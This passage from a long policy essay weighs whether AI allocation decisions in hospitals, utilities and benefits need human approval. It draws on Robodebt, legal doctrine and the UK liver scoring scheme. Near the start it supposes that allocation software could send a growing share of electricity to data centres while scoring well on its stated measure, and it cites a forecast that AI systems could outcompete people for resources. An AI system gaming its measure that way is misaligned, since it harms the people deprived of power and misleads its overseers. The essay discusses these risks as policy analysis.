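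The argument applies directly to allocation because AI systems also use scarce resources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that these systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Software that allocated electricity by what each user would pay could then send a growing share to data centres while scoring well on its stated measure.

This argument is a forecast based on incentives, and several of its steps could fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Case-level approval is also difficult to defend as the remedy, because if oversight puts firms at a competitive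 disadvantage, a firm that requires human approval of every plan will lose business to one that does not. The argument therefore supports legal requirements that bind all competitors more than it supports any one firm's decision to keep a human in charge.

### Friction among officials

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in The Regulatory Review in 2025 that too much efficiency might be incompatible with liberal democracy. Livermore thinks that a liberal state needs officials who argue with one another, demand justifications and delay orders they oppose, because this slows down hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that a good agent faithfully carries out the wishes of the person in charge. If software that carries out its orders replaced these officials, whoever controlled it would face less resistance.

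Livermore uses "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions still run by humans, and "algoarchy" for a system that has eliminated human resistance. Workers who click "approve" alone would not prevent an algoarchy, because they provide only formal control. Livermore wants institutions in which disagreement is possible and common, which demands more than a signature on each plan.

Friction has drawbacks, and Livermore accepts that Albania's automated procurement may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem. But he warns that procurement can be political. An official who steers a contract to a relative is corrupt, but giving contracts to a newly organised community may help bring it into political life, and an algorithm may not be able to distinguish the two. Automation could also deprive local officials of a way to build alliances against the governing coalition.

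This argument, unlike the worry about hidden flaws, does not weaken as software improves. Livermore says that even the best algorithms imaginable could not replace institutions in which people push back. To answer him, a utility or ministry would have to show that courts, councils or its own staff could still obstruct a bad order, however accurate its software was.

Robodebt gives this argument mixed support. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services created some friction at the start by warning in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but officials then prepared a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. Members of an appeals tribunal later set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. The government stopped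 raising debts by averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to settle a case in the Federal Court. Officials had objected for five years, but until then nobody who objected had both the power and the will to stop the scheme.

### False comfort and human abuse

Critics of the safeguard reply that a check which rarely catches anything can be worse than none, because people relax when they believe someone is checking. Robodebt supports their argument. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and reported that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), there were 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 from 2017 onward. About four in five reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable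 illegality had, in the Commission's view, become apparent.

When reviewers catch few errors, the AI's plans may be good, or the reviewers may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An organisation that cannot tell which explanation is right should not count the approvals as evidence of safety.

The other reply is that human control has also led to abuse. People designed Australia's Robodebt scheme, a minister authorised its development, and a Cabinet committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Kulveit and colleagues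 acknowledge that states and markets under human control have produced abhorrent outcomes, including genocide, but argue that these systems still depended on people, which set some limit to the harm.

That answer will not reassure someone who has received a false debt notice, but the abuses in Robodebt are not an argument for automation either. The officials who misled others wanted the scheme to proceed, and removing caseworkers left fewer people who could contradict them. The episode supports approval only by people who can see the evidence and do not answer to those who want the savings.

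### Evidence for relaxing the safeguard

Since the safeguard is conditional, its defenders should be able to say when they would give it up. The obvious first requirement is a record free of serious errors, and we can roughly estimate how long it must be. If a program makes no serious error in 3,000 cases, and future cases resemble those, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about one in 1,000. (At a rate of one in 1,000, a clean run that long would happen only about 5 per cent of the time.) It is hard to know whether future cases will resemble past ones. Three thousand ordinary nights would reveal little about how repair software performs after a hurricane. Somebody must also find out which decisions were wrong. Robodebt's managers, for example, counted completed reviews and savings, and on those measures the scheme looked like a success throughout 2016.

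The record should also cover the reviewers. A hospital where doctors make the final decision could compare patient outcomes when they followed the program's recommendations and when they didn't, adjusting for differences between the cases. If overriding the program did more harm than good over several years, the same concern for safety would be a reason to remove case-level approval, at least for cases of that kind.

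People affected by the decisions need a way to expose mistakes that the organisation has missed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever government automates decisions, those affected should have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and proposed a body to audit such systems for fairness, bias and usability. The government accepted all the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), nothing had changed by April 2026 on the legal framework for automated decisions or the audit body.

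A utility that wanted to let software schedule repairs without human approval would also need to show that it could take back control. This means showing that its own staff could take over from the software at short notice, and that it could change supplier and still run the network.

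## The case for carrying out the better plan without waiting for approval

People who judge arrangements by their outcomes dispute that it is safe to keep requiring human approval until an AI has a long clean record. Suppose a hospital's triage program would save two more patients a month than its doctors do, but the doctors go on deciding for two years while the program is tested. The delay would lead to 48 more deaths. Nobody could say which patients would have lived, but on this view their deaths count as much as any that the program might cause by mistake.

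Delay can do harm even when the reviewer changes nothing. After a storm like the one Mao and colleagues simulated, waiting half an hour for a supervisor's signature could leave every area that needs a repair crew without power for half an hour longer.

A hospital already has the right to allocate its own beds and can choose to follow the best plan it has, so this argument does not require software to have a right to rule. Someone who agrees with Estlund that being correct does not make you the boss can still ask how many deaths we should accept to keep the requirement for a doctor's signature. If a hospital overwhelmed by casualties may follow an unauthorised list for one night, why may it not do so all year, when that would save just as many people? The best answer is probably that there is no time to obtain authority in an emergency, but there is over the course of a year. That is a reason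 to obtain the authority, but hardly a reason to require a signature on every plan.

Taken further, the argument implies a duty to automate. A patient who lost a bed because a doctor changed the AI's plan could complain that the hospital had a better method and did not use it.

AI allocation decisions should be compared with the decisions people make now. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that public officials should ask whether human or digital procedures work better, without expecting either to be perfect. They want agencies to proceed case by case and automate only where this would demonstrably improve on the status quo. An agency can apply that test only if it has measured its officials' error rate.

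### Evidence that software can outperform professionals

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that compared physicians with MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work on a diagnosis together. Medical AI models usually receive all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO has to gather this information as a doctor would, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It decides what to ask, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

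The researchers tested MAI-DxO and physicians on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and on cases more typical of an emergency department. MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. A version tuned to save money still scored 81 per cent on the difficult cases, so the accuracy did not depend on ordering every possible test.

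The physicians were generalists working alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the study included neither specialists nor whole teams, who would usually take on cases as hard as those from the journal. The gap of 47 percentage points therefore probably overstates the system's lead over the people who would treat such patients. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, but all the cases were simulations, and the study did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

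Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School tested a reasoning model from OpenAI, partly on the records of real emergency patients. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one case, it correctly identified from the records that a history of lupus, an autoimmune condition, was the likely explanation for what was wrong with the patient.

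The 304 simulated cases tested diagnosis, and each had an expected answer. Allocation is different because the right choice between two patients who need the same bed depends on what someone has decided the allocation should achieve. The results still matter because a triage list depends on the diagnoses that go into it. If doctors misdiagnose half of the patients, some of those patients will be in the wrong place in the queue, however fair the rule for ordering it.

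The US Veterans Administration chose an AI system to predict which veterans were at higher risk of suicide and needed care more urgently. According to Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, the agency chose it because it outperformed even experienced psychiatrists, and one of the agency's own psychiatrists said that trained experts were "no good at it". Better risk predictions improve a waiting list only if the people at highest risk are also the ones early care helps most, which has to be tested separately.

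Flint's search for defective water pipes, one of Huq's examples, was an allocation decision because the city was choosing where to send its crews. Crews could have spent the time they took digging up sound pipes on replacing defective ones. When the city abandoned its model for human choices that found far fewer bad pipes, some households presumably kept defective pipes for longer. The residents who pressed for the change may have wanted something that the hit rate doesn't measure. After the city's water crisis, a family might reasonably have wanted its pipe checked even if a model rated it as probably safe.

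### What approval costs

An invented example shows how a careful reviewer can do more harm than good. A utility's software produces repair plans, and a person must approve each one. A bad plan does 100 units of harm if the utility carries it out, and the reviewer catches half of the bad plans. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good plans, and each wrong rejection does 10 units of harm. Waiting for approval does 0.3 units of harm per plan. The table gives the average per plan.

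| Share of plans that are bad | Gain from catching bad plans | Loss from rejecting good plans | Cost of delay | Net effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.30 | +0.21 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows, so the check goes from useful to harmful only because the software has improved. If *p* is the share of bad plans, approval gains 50*p* and loses 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.3, so it breaks even when *p* is about 1.6 per cent.

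That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the reviewer caught 80 per cent of bad plans, approval would be worthwhile as long as at least about 1 per cent of plans were bad. If a bad plan caused a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold would be 0.16 per cent. In an emergency that raised the loss from delay to 1.3 units, it would be 3.6 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that either every plan needs approval or none does. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are bad, and simple automatic checks pick out 100 for review, including 8 of the bad ones. Reviewing those 100 gains 400 units and loses 76, whereas reviewing all 1,000 gains 500 and loses 795. So even when requiring approval for every plan does net harm, it may be worth having a person review the doubtful ones, provided the checks can find them.

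The calculation leaves out several considerations that favour requiring approval. The utility cannot know the share of bad plans unless somebody checks plans, although it could check a random sample afterwards without delaying anything. Requiring approval can also help staff catch a flaw common to every plan and stay able to run the network themselves.

The calculation also omits factors that weaken the case for approval. It assumes that stopping a bad plan avoids the whole loss, which is true only if the utility has a good plan to replace it. It leaves out the reviewer's wages and treats the reviewer's skill as constant, although people may become less watchful as bad plans become rarer.

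The largest gaps in the calculation concern what its units mean. A loss of 100 counts the same whether it falls on Area 6 alone or is spread over the whole network, and someone had to choose to count it that way. The calculation also leaves out the right to decide. Engin and colleagues would not want to assign that right a value, since they think some decisions need a human even when the human makes the result worse. Their opponents can fairly reply that they should then say how much worse a result they would accept.

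### Are algorithms more consistent and easier to inspect?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning, used sensibly, can reduce human bias and make government more efficient as well as more accurate. A national benefits programme relies on thousands of officials, who may read its rules differently, neglect them or do favours for friends. Coglianese argues that software prevents much of this because it is built to optimise the objective its designers gave it and has no interests of its own. The designers must also state that objective mathematically, which could push legislatures to be clearer about what they want.

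Officials can be hard to inspect too. Huq points out that other people's minds are as much black boxes as machine-learning systems are, and that courts have needed elaborate rules of evidence to assess what people say. An auditor can check whether postcodes affect a program's answers by giving it 10,000 invented applicants who differ only in their postcodes, but a caseworker given the same applicants would soon notice the test.

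The law may not require a full explanation of how the software works. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that agencies can satisfy legal demands for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Coglianese compares such systems to a thermometer. An agency that penalises a company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could show that its software meets its stated objective at least as well as the current process.

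The comparison suits predictions better than allocation, because people can check a prediction against what later happens, but no measurement can show who ought to wait for a kidney. Testing can show that the software follows its objective, but not that the objective is right.

Coglianese's account offers an answer to Engin and colleagues' objection that consistency does not settle who is responsible. On this account, people still design, test and audit these systems, and the systems are accountable as long as those people answer to the public. That condition is sensible, but better outputs do not meet it. If a contractor sets the weights in a housing program and the ministry cannot check them, a consistent program applies the contractor's choice to every family. Anyone who wanted to tilt the results could also do so by bribing one designer rather than many officials.

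Solove and Matsumi also doubt the outputs, arguing that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. A home-care program might count a patient's falls and medicines but have no field to record that the patient's daughter is about to move away. Yet Solove and Matsumi observe that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so this objection does not support simply adding a reviewer at the end.

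Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people cannot do the checking that oversight rules require, and that the rules let agencies shirk accountability for their algorithms. Green still favours oversight, but proposes that institutions take it on instead of leaving it to individual officials.

Coglianese also worries that an automated state would lack empathy, and wants people to still be able to speak to a human who acknowledges their situation. An agency could provide this without giving that human a veto, though people might not feel heard by someone who could not change the outcome.

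### A right to a well-calibrated decision

If a human reviewer at the end of the process adds little, the people affected may benefit more from being entitled to a good system. For this reason, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one.

In statistics, a forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. A program that gives each of 1,000 patients a 10 per cent chance of dying without an intensive-care bed is well calibrated for that group if about 100 of them would die without one. A program could pass this test by giving every patient the average risk, but that would not help decide who gets the bed. Huq's standard is broader and also covers data quality and fair treatment.

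In the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq describes a person's claim as being to a well-calibrated instrument more than to a correct decision. Huq says American constitutional law already treats accuracy similarly. Courts ask whether a procedure keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, and do not promise each person a correct result.

Huq also argues that individual appeals can add errors. If most appeals against low exam grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved those grades, and human reviewers wrongly raise some of the grades, the total number of errors rises. Huq therefore wants reviewers to examine the tool's overall performance as well as single cases. A correction to the tool can improve every later decision, while a successful appeal may help only the person who made it.

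A right of this kind would have been a strong basis for challenging Robodebt, because the fault was in the averaging method rather than in a few unusual files. It offers less to someone like Catherine Taylor, who was wrongly flagged by a background check when she applied for housing assistance. The check might have counted as a good instrument if it had been right 99 times in 100, but she would still have been refused.

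Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, propose a body that continually monitors whether a government system remains fair and well calibrated. For individual decisions, they would let AI grant benefits by itself but send refusals to a human administrator, with an advocate for the applicant. This works when everyone who qualifies can receive the benefit. When the number of beds or homes is fixed, it has the same problem as the rule in AllotNet, because giving a place to one applicant means refusing another.

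Huq limits the proposal to decisions with enough historical data and a measurable outcome to predict. A program trained on hundreds of thousands of hospital admissions might qualify. One that ranks flood defences against a once-in-a-century storm has very few outcomes to learn from, and a right to good calibration would be of little use there if nobody could measure how well calibrated the program was.

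### Procedural rights in an automated state

Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* argues that the law may have to change. The essay leaves people to choose the principles for allocating state resources. But it argues that once an agency has settled on a principle, software that optimises for it will almost invariably allocate resources better than officials alone, and that some long-standing procedural rights could then be an obstacle.

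One of them is the right to a reasonable decision. A machine may reach a good plan on grounds that no human would have considered. The essay's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol struck expert observers as quite unlike a human's. A court that judged a repair schedule by human standards of reasoning might reject a schedule that worked.

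The law also requires the person with authority to make the decision. If an official defers to the software through automation bias, the decision is void. According to the essay, software will eventually be so much better than the people working with it that their interventions make the results worse. Insisting on a real human decision would then damage the service the public receives.

Officials must also consider each case on its merits and may not bind themselves to a fixed policy. The essay weighs the risk that people may decide similar cases inconsistently against the risk that machines may treat different cases the same way. It accepts more errors of the second kind if human intervention does make the service worse.

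That trade will look better to people whose circumstances are ordinary. A rigid program makes the same mistake about the same sort of person every time, whereas inconsistent officials spread at least some of their mistakes across different people. If a utility's records omit home oxygen machines, then in every power cut its software will fail to account for the people who depend on them. Those people have the most to lose from giving up individual consideration, and they may be too few to affect the average outcome.

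The essay proposes that the law focus less on whether an official surrendered their judgement and more on how the agency bought and tested the system. Agencies would have to document where the technology came from and how well it works, disclose any commercial interests, and assess its effects on the people concerned. The essay presents much of this as conjecture, and its case depends on human intervention making the service worse. An agency would have to show that this is true of its own decisions, since a high score in diagnosis is weak evidence of how well a system would manage a housing queue.

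The essay also describes a simpler route, in which a legislature passes a law allowing an agency to use a particular system, or lets a department head approve one. The software could then act without waiting for a signature on each plan, because someone with the right to decide would already have given permission.

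## The case for authorising rules and limits in advance

When a legislature lets an agency run a program without approving each plan, it consents once, before any plan exists. Advocates of standing authorisation think this is enough, because a legitimate body has set the aim, the rule and the limits, and every decision within them has that body's authority. Suppose a utility's board asks its software for the cheapest repair schedule that keeps every area's blackout within twelve hours. If the software sends a crew to Area 6 in the tenth hour, the board has in effect decided that Area 6 should wait that long, even though no member has seen the schedule.

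People authorised rules and limits in advance long before AI. Doctors write standing orders that let nurses vaccinate any adult who meets listed criteria. Committees adopt organ ranking rules before they know which patients will benefit. Investors give fund managers mandates, and engineers choose the settings at which relays disconnect a faulty power line. Coglianese and Lehr argue that existing law can accommodate machine learning too, if responsible officials deploy it.

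### What a legislature may delegate

Legislatures often create agencies to handle matters that legislators don't understand well. An agency may therefore know more than the legislators who are supposed to control it, and it may come to pursue its own aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, argues that people who delegate decisions to advanced AI systems face both problems, and that administrative law offers useful ways to manage them.

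Caputo writes about governing AI itself, but two of his examples are allocation decisions. One is how a company should divide its limited capacity for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He thinks it might be reasonable to let an AI system make these allocations if it had to explain them and a person approved very large shifts. The other is computing power, which companies already ration among users, partly with software. If access to it became essential to modern life, users might need rights they could enforce against whoever cut them off.

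In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, making clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court heard a challenge to a fund that subsidises basic communications services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies, but set no cap. The Court upheld the scheme because the statute defined who could benefit and confined the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used. It added that a cap does not guarantee real limits, since an agency could have unlimited power below it.

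The utility board's twelve-hour limit would have the same weakness on its own, because many schedules would satisfy it and the board would have given no guidance on choosing between them.

The American test is easy to pass. The Court has found only two statutes too vague, both in 1935. Its interest in a stricter rule "seems to be losing steam", according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Caputo points to a tougher requirement, that Congress be extremely explicit when it delegates major questions. He suggests that humans might keep some choices for themselves, such as the thresholds for critical risks, or at least supervise them closely.

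The FCC case gives less support to letting a delegate carry out its own plans. A private company forecasts the fund's costs each quarter, and the FCC reviews the forecasts before setting the charge. The challengers called this rubber-stamping. The Court replied that the forecasts could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that this was enough. The company's role was lawful because it only gave advice, but repair software that dispatches crews by itself does more than advise. Advocates can answer that the software is the agency's own tool and not a separate party, but that answer is weaker if an outside firm owns the model and chooses its settings.

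### The duty not to surrender discretion

English law requires officials to make their own decisions rather than delegate them, but this rule is looser for ministers. Under the Carltona doctrine, named after a 1943 case, civil servants may exercise a minister's powers. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), the UK Supreme Court judge Sales warns that neither this doctrine nor a statutory power to delegate to a person necessarily extends to a machine.

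Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the principle against delegation now allows a great deal of delegation within government. Courts developed the principle to suit the administration that emerged in 1940s Britain, ostensibly to ensure that the proper decision-maker kept discretion and, with it, political accountability. Butler concludes that the principle faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms.

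Butler's history supports the case for standing authorisation, because it suggests that the accountable person often did not make each decision anyway. But civil servants can explain themselves, refuse an improper instruction and notice that a file looks odd, so a principle that works for them may be too loose for software. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, takes a stricter view. Public law by default holds a human responsible for the exercise of statutory powers and assumes that someone can give clear reasons. Bateman thinks that, until algorithmic decisions meet those standards, lawyers should be sceptical that agencies can automate such powers. A legislature can remove much of the doubt by expressly authorising automation, as Finland did in 2023.

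Officials who have a duty to consider each case on its merits may still adopt a policy, but they must listen to anyone who says their case is different. A council could use a formula to allocate homes, for example, but could not ignore a family whose circumstances the formula left out. Sales thinks this duty may make it unlawful to automate discretionary decisions without oversight. He adds, however, that courts increasingly see consistent policies as good administration if those policies allow for unusual cases.

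Courts enforce these duties through judicial review. A judge usually asks whether a decision was within the official's powers, procedurally fair and reasonable, not whether it was the best one. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) describes *Johnson* (2020), a successful challenge to Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. To make the benefit easy to automate, its regulations counted whatever pay arrived in each monthly assessment period. If someone's payday is the 28th and their assessment period also starts on the 28th, an employer who pays two days early because the 28th is a Sunday puts two months' wages in one period, and the benefit drops sharply. The government argued that it needed a simple rule to automate payments to millions of people. The Court of Appeal held that no reasonable decision-maker could justify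 the result.

A rule approved in advance can therefore still be challenged, but only if somebody brings the challenge. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), the UK has seen very few challenges over the past ten years, although automation is widespread in government. Sales observes that claimants may need to get access to the program's code, and experts to explain it, within the short deadlines for judicial review.

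### When a standing authorisation would bind

These doctrines suggest that a standing authorisation needs a competent body, public terms, a limited scope, a power to revoke and a right of appeal. There is also a good case for an expiry date.

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, in the version published by Finlex (2003), the state's legal database, meets most of these conditions for ordinary administrative decisions. Under the 2023 amendments, an authority may decide a case automatically only if the case needs no individual consideration or a person has already assessed the parts that do. The authority must write the processing rules beforehand. It must also tell people that their decision was automatic and where to find the document that introduced the automation. People can demand a free review unless the decision grants what they asked for. At Finnish Customs, an official issues any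 review decision that goes against the applicant.

A body can approve only the choices it has the authority to make. A utility's board, for example, can schedule its crews, but it cannot override a regulator's ruling that hospitals come first.

The terms must also be specific enough to guide whoever applies them. Sales describes a 2020 case about live facial recognition in South Wales, in which the Court of Appeal found that the legal framework left individual police officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A board that authorised "fair and efficient" repairs would similarly leave the software's supplier to decide what that meant.

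Justice Kavanaugh's concurring opinion in the FCC case quotes an earlier ruling that Congress can always modify or withdraw the authority it delegates. A utility's board can do the same in practice only if it has a fallback.

The Finnish provisions on automatic decisions set no expiry date. A rule without an expiry date continues until a majority of the board votes to end it, even if the storms, the customers and the board's members have all changed. Setting a date makes the rule lapse unless a majority votes to keep it. The board needs a fallback schedule here too, or it will renew any rule to avoid leaving the crews without one.

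### Cases that nobody foresaw

Suppose the board adopts its rule in spring. In autumn, a storm floods a nursing home, and the staff move forty residents into a school gymnasium in Area 6. The utility's records list the building as a school, which is normally empty at night, so the software schedules its power to be restored after eleven hours. The schedule complies with the rule, but no board member decided that forty frail people should go without power for that long to save money.

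Engin and colleagues' fifth premise, that some decisions depend on circumstances no earlier rule could have specified, applies to cases like this. People who write a rule can base it only on facts they think of. When another fact turns out to matter, the rule still produces an answer, so nothing alerts anyone that a judgement is missing. The board is accountable for adopting the rule, but nobody weighed the residents' needs against the cost. Better drafting would not remove the problem, because a more careful board would have overlooked something else. If authority extends only to what the board decided, it does not extend to the gymnasium.

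One reply is that the board knew the rule would produce some surprising results and accepted them anyway. Kavanaugh quotes Justice Scalia's remark that no statute can be entirely precise, and few people would conclude from this that legislators authorise only what they foresee. But Scalia was arguing that some judgements must be left "to the officers executing the law", and software that applies a rule literally leaves no officers to make them.

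The reply works better for limits on outcomes. The twelve-hour limit protects the people in the gymnasium regardless of why they are there. By setting it, the board decided the longest anyone should wait, even in an emergency it had not imagined, but it did not decide that an eleven-hour wait was acceptable for these people.

Another reply is to send unusual cases to a person. The company that runs the FCC's fund must ask the Commission for guidance if the rules are unclear or do not address a situation. According to the Finnish Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, a case that does not meet the conditions for automation goes to a human. Sales suggests that AI could triage cases by raising "red flags" for officials.

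This works only if the software can detect unusual cases. It can do so when the oddity appears in its data, such as a wind stronger than in any past storm or a missing address, but not when the data omit the fact that matters, as with the gymnasium, which looks like any other empty school in the utility's records.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 cases are unusual, and the reason appears in the data for 60 of them. A detector flags 90 per cent of those 60 and 5 per cent of all other cases. Staff would review about 550 cases to find 56 unusual ones, and would miss 44. Even a detector that caught all 60 could find the other 40 only by luck. An agency could estimate how many unusual cases the detector misses by having staff investigate a random sample of unflagged cases. Staff would have to talk to the people concerned, because the missing information would not be in the file.

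The nursing home's staff know where the residents are, so a phone line to someone who can change the schedule could catch a case that no detector would. British law now relies more on people to raise objections. According to Sales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confined the general ban on solely automated decisions to decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records. In return, organisations must let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rights help only people who use them, and most recipients in the Robodebt pilot never contacted the department.

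When a resource is scarce, reviewing one case affects the others. If someone spends an hour checking on the gymnasium, the crew must wait or go elsewhere, so the authorisation should state what happens in the meantime.

Even with all these measures, some cases will remain that nobody decided. That seems tolerable for housing grants or short power cuts, where someone can usually correct the mistake later. It is much harder to accept for a hospital's last ventilator, because a patient whose case the rule didn't cover may die before they can appeal.

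### Why a learned model is harder to authorise

A board member who had thought of the gymnasium could have worked out the result of a published formula before the vote and asked for an exception. According to Sales, even well-informed people cannot predict the results of a learned model. The board can run trials, but the result in one case may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Nobody can write out the rule the model follows, so the board is approving only an aim and a test record.

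People who write a formula at least choose which facts count. A learned model relies on patterns in its training data, and might treat frequent complaints as a sign of urgency, which would favour districts where people complain more. An update can also change the model's answers without changing its stated aim, so an authorisation should cover one version of the model and lapse when the supplier replaces it.

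Caputo's analogy with agencies offers a partial answer. Judges often cannot follow an agency's technical reasoning either, so they check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. He thinks that studying a model's inner workings, or monitoring the reasoning it writes out, could eventually give people better assurance than they get from human officials. That depends on whether the written reasons actually produced the allocation.

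Finland's legislators were more cautious. Hirvonen (2023) described their bill as limited to rule-based automation. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, automates only duties that need no case-by-case consideration, under rules it defines in advance.

A utility could also publish limits on a learned model's plans and have conventional software reject any plan that breaks them. The board would then authorise the limits, but the model would still choose between Area 2 and Area 6 within them. Wider limits would weaken the board's claim to have decided who waits.

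## Who decides what makes one plan better

Anyone who wants to carry out the better plan, or authorise it in advance, relies on a score, and somebody has to decide what the score should measure. Suppose a hospital has one donated liver and three patients who could receive it. Their doctors expect them to live the following numbers of years.

| Patient | Without the transplant | With the transplant | Gain |
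|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 6 |

A rule that puts the most urgent patient first gives the liver to A. A rule that favours the longest life after the operation gives it to C, and one that favours the greatest gain in years of life gives it to B. All three rules use the same forecasts. A program that maximises gain could correctly report that choosing B over A adds 4.2 years of life. A's family could accept that figure and still think that someone with ten weeks to live should come first.

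Who gets the liver also depends on a setting that sounds technical, the period over which the program counts gains. Suppose it counts only the first five years after the decision, and the forecasts are certain. A still gains 3.8 years. B would have lived for two of the five years anyway, so B gains 3. C would have lived through all five and gains nothing. The liver now goes to A, although the aim is still the greatest gain.

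The forecasts can be wrong. Over whole lifetimes, B ranks ahead of C only because the doctors expect B to live for two years without a transplant. If B would really live for five, B's gain falls to 5 and the hospital should have chosen C by its own rule. The claim that an AI's plan is better therefore depends partly on forecasts, which later events can refute, and partly on a rule that somebody chose.

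### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public agency that allocates donated organs in the UK, had to make this choice when it designed its liver scheme. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three goals the agency considered: the patient's need (the rule that picks A), the use made of the liver, or utility (C), and the benefit from the transplant (B). The charity explains that the goals can't all count equally because "they would each pick a different person".

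NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group in 2013 to compare ways of offering livers, according to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). It asked the group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit, and the scheme started in March 2018.

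*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the designers tested the scheme. They used national records to build one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated which patients in a separate set would have received livers under rules based on need, utility and benefit. The simulation could show what each rule would do, but the designers still needed a standard for judging the results. If the agency had asked only for the fewest deaths on the waiting list, the group might have preferred the need-based rule, which has that aim.

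The resulting Transplant Benefit Score is a patient's estimated survival over the next five years with a particular liver, minus their estimated survival without it. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates the score for each patient from 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score anywhere in the UK gets the first offer. For most patients, time spent waiting does not count.

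The score governs only some livers. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, as do some children. When livers reach the main adult list, a random draw reserves about one in ten for people with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. According to the agency's policy, most centres choose the one in greatest need. These livers made up about a quarter of UK liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, so the UK has used at least two definitions of the best recipient at once.

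### Who approved the score, and what doctors can change

NHS Blood and Transplant's authority comes from government directions issued in 2005. *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, published by the agency, quotes them as requiring it to have regard to the effective use of organs, people's safety and survival, and equity. The quoted passage does not rank these aims, so the agency and its advisers had to rank them. The agency's Liver Advisory Group wrote the policy and discussed the principles with patient groups, and an internal clinical governance group approved the current version in August 2025.

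Doctors make the final decision on each transplant, but they do not decide how patients are ranked. A transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond to an offer. It can decline if the liver looks unsuitable for the named patient, but it cannot give the liver to another of its patients. If it declines, the offer passes to the next person on the national list.

Suppose B's surgeon thinks the sickest patient should always come first. The surgeon can refuse the liver on B's behalf, but that would take away B's chance of a transplant without ensuring that A gets one. A veto over individual matches lets the surgeon stop a bad one, but gives the surgeon almost no influence over the criteria for judging them.

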